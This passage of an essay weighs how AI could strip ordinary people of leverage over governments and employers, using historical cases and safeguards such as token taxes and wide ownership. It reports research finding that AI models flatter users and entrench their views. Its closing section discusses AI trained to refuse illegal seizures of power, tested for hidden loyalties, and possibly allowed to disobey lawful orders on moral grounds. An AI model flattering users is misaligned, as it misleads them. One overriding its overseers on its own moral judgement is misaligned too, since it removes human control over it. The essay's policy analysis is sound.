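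AI also makes the number of people who appear to support a cause less convincing. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million using software. Language models can now give each fake comment its own wording. In 1792 hundreds of petitions against the slave trade, with nearly 400,000 signatures, showed Parliament how many people cared, but the same number of names collected online today may show very little. A crowd in a square is still hard to fake, so people have a reason to keep meeting in person.

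### Attention and quieter policing

The effect on the attention protests attract could be worse. Policing with AI would probably look more like Albany, where the police chief's quiet arrests meant the campaign achieved almost nothing, than like Birmingham, where cameras filmed the dogs and hoses. If the police can identify organisers from their messages and stop them on the way to a march, there will be no confrontation to photograph.

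There is some evidence that surveillance already reduces protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The data on unrest come from news reports, so the apparent drop may partly reflect better censorship. Facial recognition is also much simpler than the systems Davidson and his co-authors have in mind.

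AI could also let officials appear to listen. Anderson remarked that Southern officials during the civil rights era would have let people talk at a table forever. A chatbot that answers each complaint politely and at length could do the same for millions of people, at almost no expense and without any official taking part.

Still, people who have no leverage can get public attention. Emmett Till's mother had no leverage over the men who killed her son, but the photographs of his body moved a great many people. Such photographs move only people who believe they are real, and AI-generated images now give anyone who doesn't want to believe a photograph an excuse to call it fake.

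### Cost without cooperation

Disruption that works by imposing a burden would lose the most power. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose force when employers can bring in AI workers, and boycotts to weaken when people have less money to spend. Refusing to pay tax would put little pressure on a government funded by the profits of AI companies. Governments have also been limited by the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders, and by the need to avoid mistreating the population they recruit from. Automated forces would weaken both limits.

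People without jobs could still do damage by blocking roads or cutting cables, because AI runs in data centres that need power lines, cooling and chips from a few factories. But such sabotage is closer to the Seminoles' war against removal than to the Montgomery boycott. The boycotters could hurt the bus company by staying away, whereas saboteurs have to break something and risk looking like a threat to everyone. If Wasow's findings about the 1960s are any guide, saboteurs would also lose sympathy. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and end it before it put real pressure on the government.

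### From coal to oil

Workers have lost leverage to a new technology before. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal helped create mass democracy. Industrial countries got most of their energy from a few coalfields, where miners worked underground and largely out of their managers' sight. Trains carried the coal along fixed routes to ports, factories and power stations. A fairly small number of miners, railwaymen and dockers could therefore stop much of the economy by stopping the coal. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. Mitchell argues that this power helped workers win the vote, union rights and social insurance.

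Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines carried it without train crews, and tankers could sail to another port if dockers went on strike. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners.

Striking British miners had less leverage once the country could generate enough electricity without them. Their strike in early 1972 caused power cuts, and within weeks the government agreed to a large pay rise. Before the strike of 1984–85, the government built up stocks of coal. During that strike, power stations burned far more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strikers held out for almost a year and won nothing.

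Yet miners kept the vote when they lost their leverage, and western European countries greatly expanded their welfare states in the same decades that they turned to oil. This suggests that rights do not necessarily vanish as soon as the leverage behind them does. But these countries still depended on nearly everyone else for work, taxes and votes. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a different situation, in which society depends on almost nobody.

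### The end of the mass army

Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied governments' dependence on soldiers in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), using data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made armies of millions possible in the nineteenth century because governments could now move and feed them. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful, and governments reduced them.

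Scheve and Stasavage argued in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that mass armies changed what people thought was fair. When governments conscripted poor men, the conscripts' supporters could demand that rich men who stayed at home pay more tax. The top American income tax rate rose from 15 per cent in 1916 to 77 per cent in 1918.

Conscription also let excluded groups press their demands by refusing to serve. In March 1948 the Black union leader A. Philip Randolph told a Senate committee that he would urge young men to resist the draft as long as the army was segregated. President Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces that July. He also needed Black votes in Northern cities that autumn, so the threat to the draft was probably only part of his reason.

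Rights that people win through leverage can outlast that leverage, at least where the state still depends on them in other ways. The United States lowered the voting age to eighteen in 1971, after a campaign which argued that people old enough to fight were old enough to vote. It stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and eighteen-year-olds have kept the vote for more than fifty years since. High taxes on the rich lasted less well, with the top income tax rate falling from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, though many things besides the smaller army contributed to that.

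Drago and Laine take a much older example from a study of competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Evidence about ancient inequality is thin, but the example suggests that military technology can spread power as well as concentrate it.

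### Will human work keep its value?

One reply is that AI will not replace people as completely as the argument assumes. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes what AI could technically do from what companies hand over to it. Adoption may lag far behind ability because companies also consider whether replacing people would be profitable and how much they would have to reorganise. Customers may also want a person to do some jobs.

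Drago and Laine answer that parents may always want human teachers for their children, but a state that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. They may underrate parents, who vote and who want their children to learn for reasons besides a future salary. The bigger weakness in the argument they are answering is that work can be valuable without giving the worker any leverage. A strike by nursing home carers would immediately hurt the residents but would hardly affect the owners of AI companies.

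Slow adoption would still matter a great deal because it would give people more years to bargain. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to spread at different speeds under different institutions, and thinks the European Union's labour and welfare policies may soften the effects there. But countries that kept more people in work could fall behind economically or militarily, and this competitive pressure is what Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

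### Resistance before it is too late

Jedlička also objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers while society slides towards disaster, with every reaction making the problem worse and hardly anyone organising to stop it. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has excluded, and he notes that many of those now under threat are skilled professionals who know how to organise. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting very powerful AI, which could happen before anyone has built such AI.

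This is a fair criticism, and the strikes in Hollywood and at the ports support it. Jedlička also cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots, in which English farm workers broke threshing machines from 1830, though he concedes that the effects of both were mostly short-lived. The Swing Riots are the more interesting precedent because the farm workers were easy to replace. Southern England had more labourers than farmers wanted, especially in winter, when threshing by hand had been their main work. A strike would have achieved little, so they destroyed the machines and burned hayricks.

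After farm workers in England destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830, the courts had nineteen rioters hanged and nearly 500 transported to Australia. But in *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not come back on the same scale for years. Workers whom the machines could replace had won something by making the machines dangerous to own. They could do it because they moved at night through villages where few people would inform on them. Modern surveillance would make that much harder, so the riots are better evidence that people will resist AI than that they will succeed.

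### Votes without leverage

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners. It considers the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment, and answers in part that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Voting does not depend on having a job. Retired people who own nothing can still vote, and politicians in democracies take great care not to offend pensioners.

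However, votes matter only if officials count them and soldiers accept the result. Black men in Mississippi had a constitutional right to vote in 1875, and planters badly needed their labour, yet armed clubs took control of the state. The Cherokee lost their land even though they had won in the Supreme Court. In both cases the federal government could have enforced the law but chose not to. AI would make this problem worse if it replaced the officials and soldiers who might refuse to help a leader ignore an election.

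Norway offers more hope, since it has stayed a democracy and shared its oil money widely. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Good institutions can apparently survive a large income that does not come from citizens. Norway is only a partial test, though, because its economy still runs on its citizens' work and, according to Drago and Laine, about 70 per cent of its public revenue comes from sources other than oil.

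### Cheap generosity

If AI makes an economy many times richer, the powerful could give everyone a comfortable life for a small share of their wealth. Anderson's own theory gives some reason to hope they would. If self-interest distorts moral judgement, people should judge better when they have less at stake, as the Northern states did over slavery. The powerful would have no motive to believe that other people are fit only to serve if they no longer needed servants.

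But not needing people's labour removes only one motive for mistreating them. Georgia mistreated the Cherokee because it wanted their land. AI needs land and enormous amounts of electricity, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run businesses might outbid people for both. The owners of such businesses would have a strong motive to believe that human towns use these resources badly.

Wealth does not guarantee generosity either. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle took the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which persuaded some rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine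 doubt that revolts would frighten a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also point out that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them when the fear passes.

Even lasting generosity would not satisfy Anderson. In Jamaica, planters and abolitionists learned what the freed people wanted only when the freed people refused to work on the old terms. People living on an allowance others had designed could be comfortable and still have no way to show what was wrong with it.

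### Sympathetic outsiders

Northern voters and British petitioners had no leverage over slaveholders, but they could help end slavery because they had political power. If AI made nearly everybody dispensable, most sympathetic bystanders would have as little power as the people they wanted to help. The outsiders with the power to help would be other governments and the few people who still controlled AI.

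Some of those few might well care. Straight Americans came to support same-sex marriage while they could still vote it down, so the argument from dispensability would be wrong if it implied that power makes sympathy impossible. But animals have had to rely on human sympathy alone, and it has protected horses and dogs much better than chickens.

### Advisers that correct their users

AI might also make the powerful less biased. Condorcet's wife could challenge his views about women, but nobody near him could do the same for his views about slaves. A ruler with a good AI adviser could ask it at any hour how a policy looks to the people under it, and have it examine his excuses. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that argument from an AI can shift stubborn beliefs. They had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed.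 Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

But these participants' wealth did not depend on their theories, and they did not choose an adviser who agreed with them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eleven AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly than those of a less flattering model. Powerful people who can choose their own advisers will probably choose ones that flatter them.

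An honest AI adviser would help a ruler get the facts right, help that the proslavery writers Thornwell and Fitzhugh needed. But the ruler could switch it off, and it would speak for people who had not chosen it, much like the white abolitionists who told Frederick Douglass to leave the philosophy to them.

### Rights and income fixed in advance

Most proposed safeguards try to protect people even if they lose their leverage. One idea is to guarantee rights and incomes now, while people can still strike and vote for them. But a guarantee can go unenforced. The Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting stayed in the Constitution throughout Jim Crow, when it was largely unenforced in the South. The amendment still gave later protesters and lawyers a promise to enforce, and their task would have been harder without it.

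Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents something like a guaranteed income, a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. When oil revenue fell in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payments, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans still get a dividend, but politicians now argue over its size every year. A guarantee seems to hold best when ending it would require changing the constitution, and even then it protects people only if the courts and the police remain independent.

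Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in any income paid by the state, because it gives the government power over the people who receive it. Citizens who pay taxes have some power over their government. Redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people depend more on the state at a time when the state depended less on them.

### Taxes on AI use

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax". Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and AI companies already charge by the token. The tax would add a percentage to the price final users pay. Cloud companies that run the models would check the token count and report it to the government. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, even if the company is based elsewhere.

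To show why governments might need such a tax, Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national output that a government could raise by taxing labour:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable base shrinks when taxes on work rise. Suppose ε is 0.5. If workers receive 60 per cent of all income, the maximum revenue is about 46 per cent of output. If they receive 10 per cent, it is less than 10 per cent of output, which is too little to fund a modern welfare state.

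Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while they still have reasons to care about citizens. The timing makes sense, but the proposal has practical gaps, some of which the paper lists. Companies could avoid the tax by running models on their own machines, where no cloud provider counts the tokens, and countries with leading AI companies might block it. Irwin and colleagues also overstate the danger by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

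A larger problem is that a token tax would replace the lost revenue without making the government depend on its citizens again. A government funded by token taxes would want people and companies to use as much AI as possible. It would be in roughly the position of a state funded by oil, and its citizens would have to rely on elections to make it spend the revenue on them.

### Wide ownership

If everyone owned part of the AI economy, people would have an income that was not a gift from the state. Drago and Laine go further and want ordinary people to control AI systems that work for them individually, starting with a preference for tools that make workers more productive over tools that replace them. Controlling such systems would come closer to preserving people's leverage than receiving an allowance would, because people who control something useful can withhold it.

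But ownership can be hard to keep. Between 1992 and 1994 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply or put them into funds that failed, and within a few years a small group controlled the most valuable firms. A rule against selling would prevent this, but somebody with a ten-millionth of a company still has no real say in how it is run. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who observes that English landowners were very rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to new entrepreneurs. Owners also rely on courts and police to protect their property, as the Cherokee farmers in Georgia did.

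### AI that refuses orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to take over one of human officials' most important roles, refusing to help anyone seize power illegally. Developers would train the systems to refuse, and outside experts would test them for hidden loyalties. Military AI would have to obey the law, and no single person would control a large part of it.

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has sometimes decided whether a government survived. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, the commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in May 1989, his superiors arrested him and sent the army in under other officers.

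AI refusal might be more reliable than human refusal, because every copy of a well-trained system would refuse in the same circumstances. A government could not simply replace the copy that refused with another, as it could with a disobedient general. But this uniformity also makes AI refusal fragile, because anyone who retrained or replaced the whole system would overcome all the refusals at once. It is therefore very important that several independent groups have to approve any such change.

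The plan also protects existing law, whatever that law is. Congress authorised Cherokee removal, and the Fugitive Slave Act required officials to return Anthony Burns to slavery in 1854. A law-abiding AI police force would have marched him to the ship that took him back. Joseph Hayes, a captain in the Boston police, resigned rather than take part. For AI to refuse as Hayes did, people would have to let it disobey lawful orders on moral grounds and trust its moral judgement over the law.
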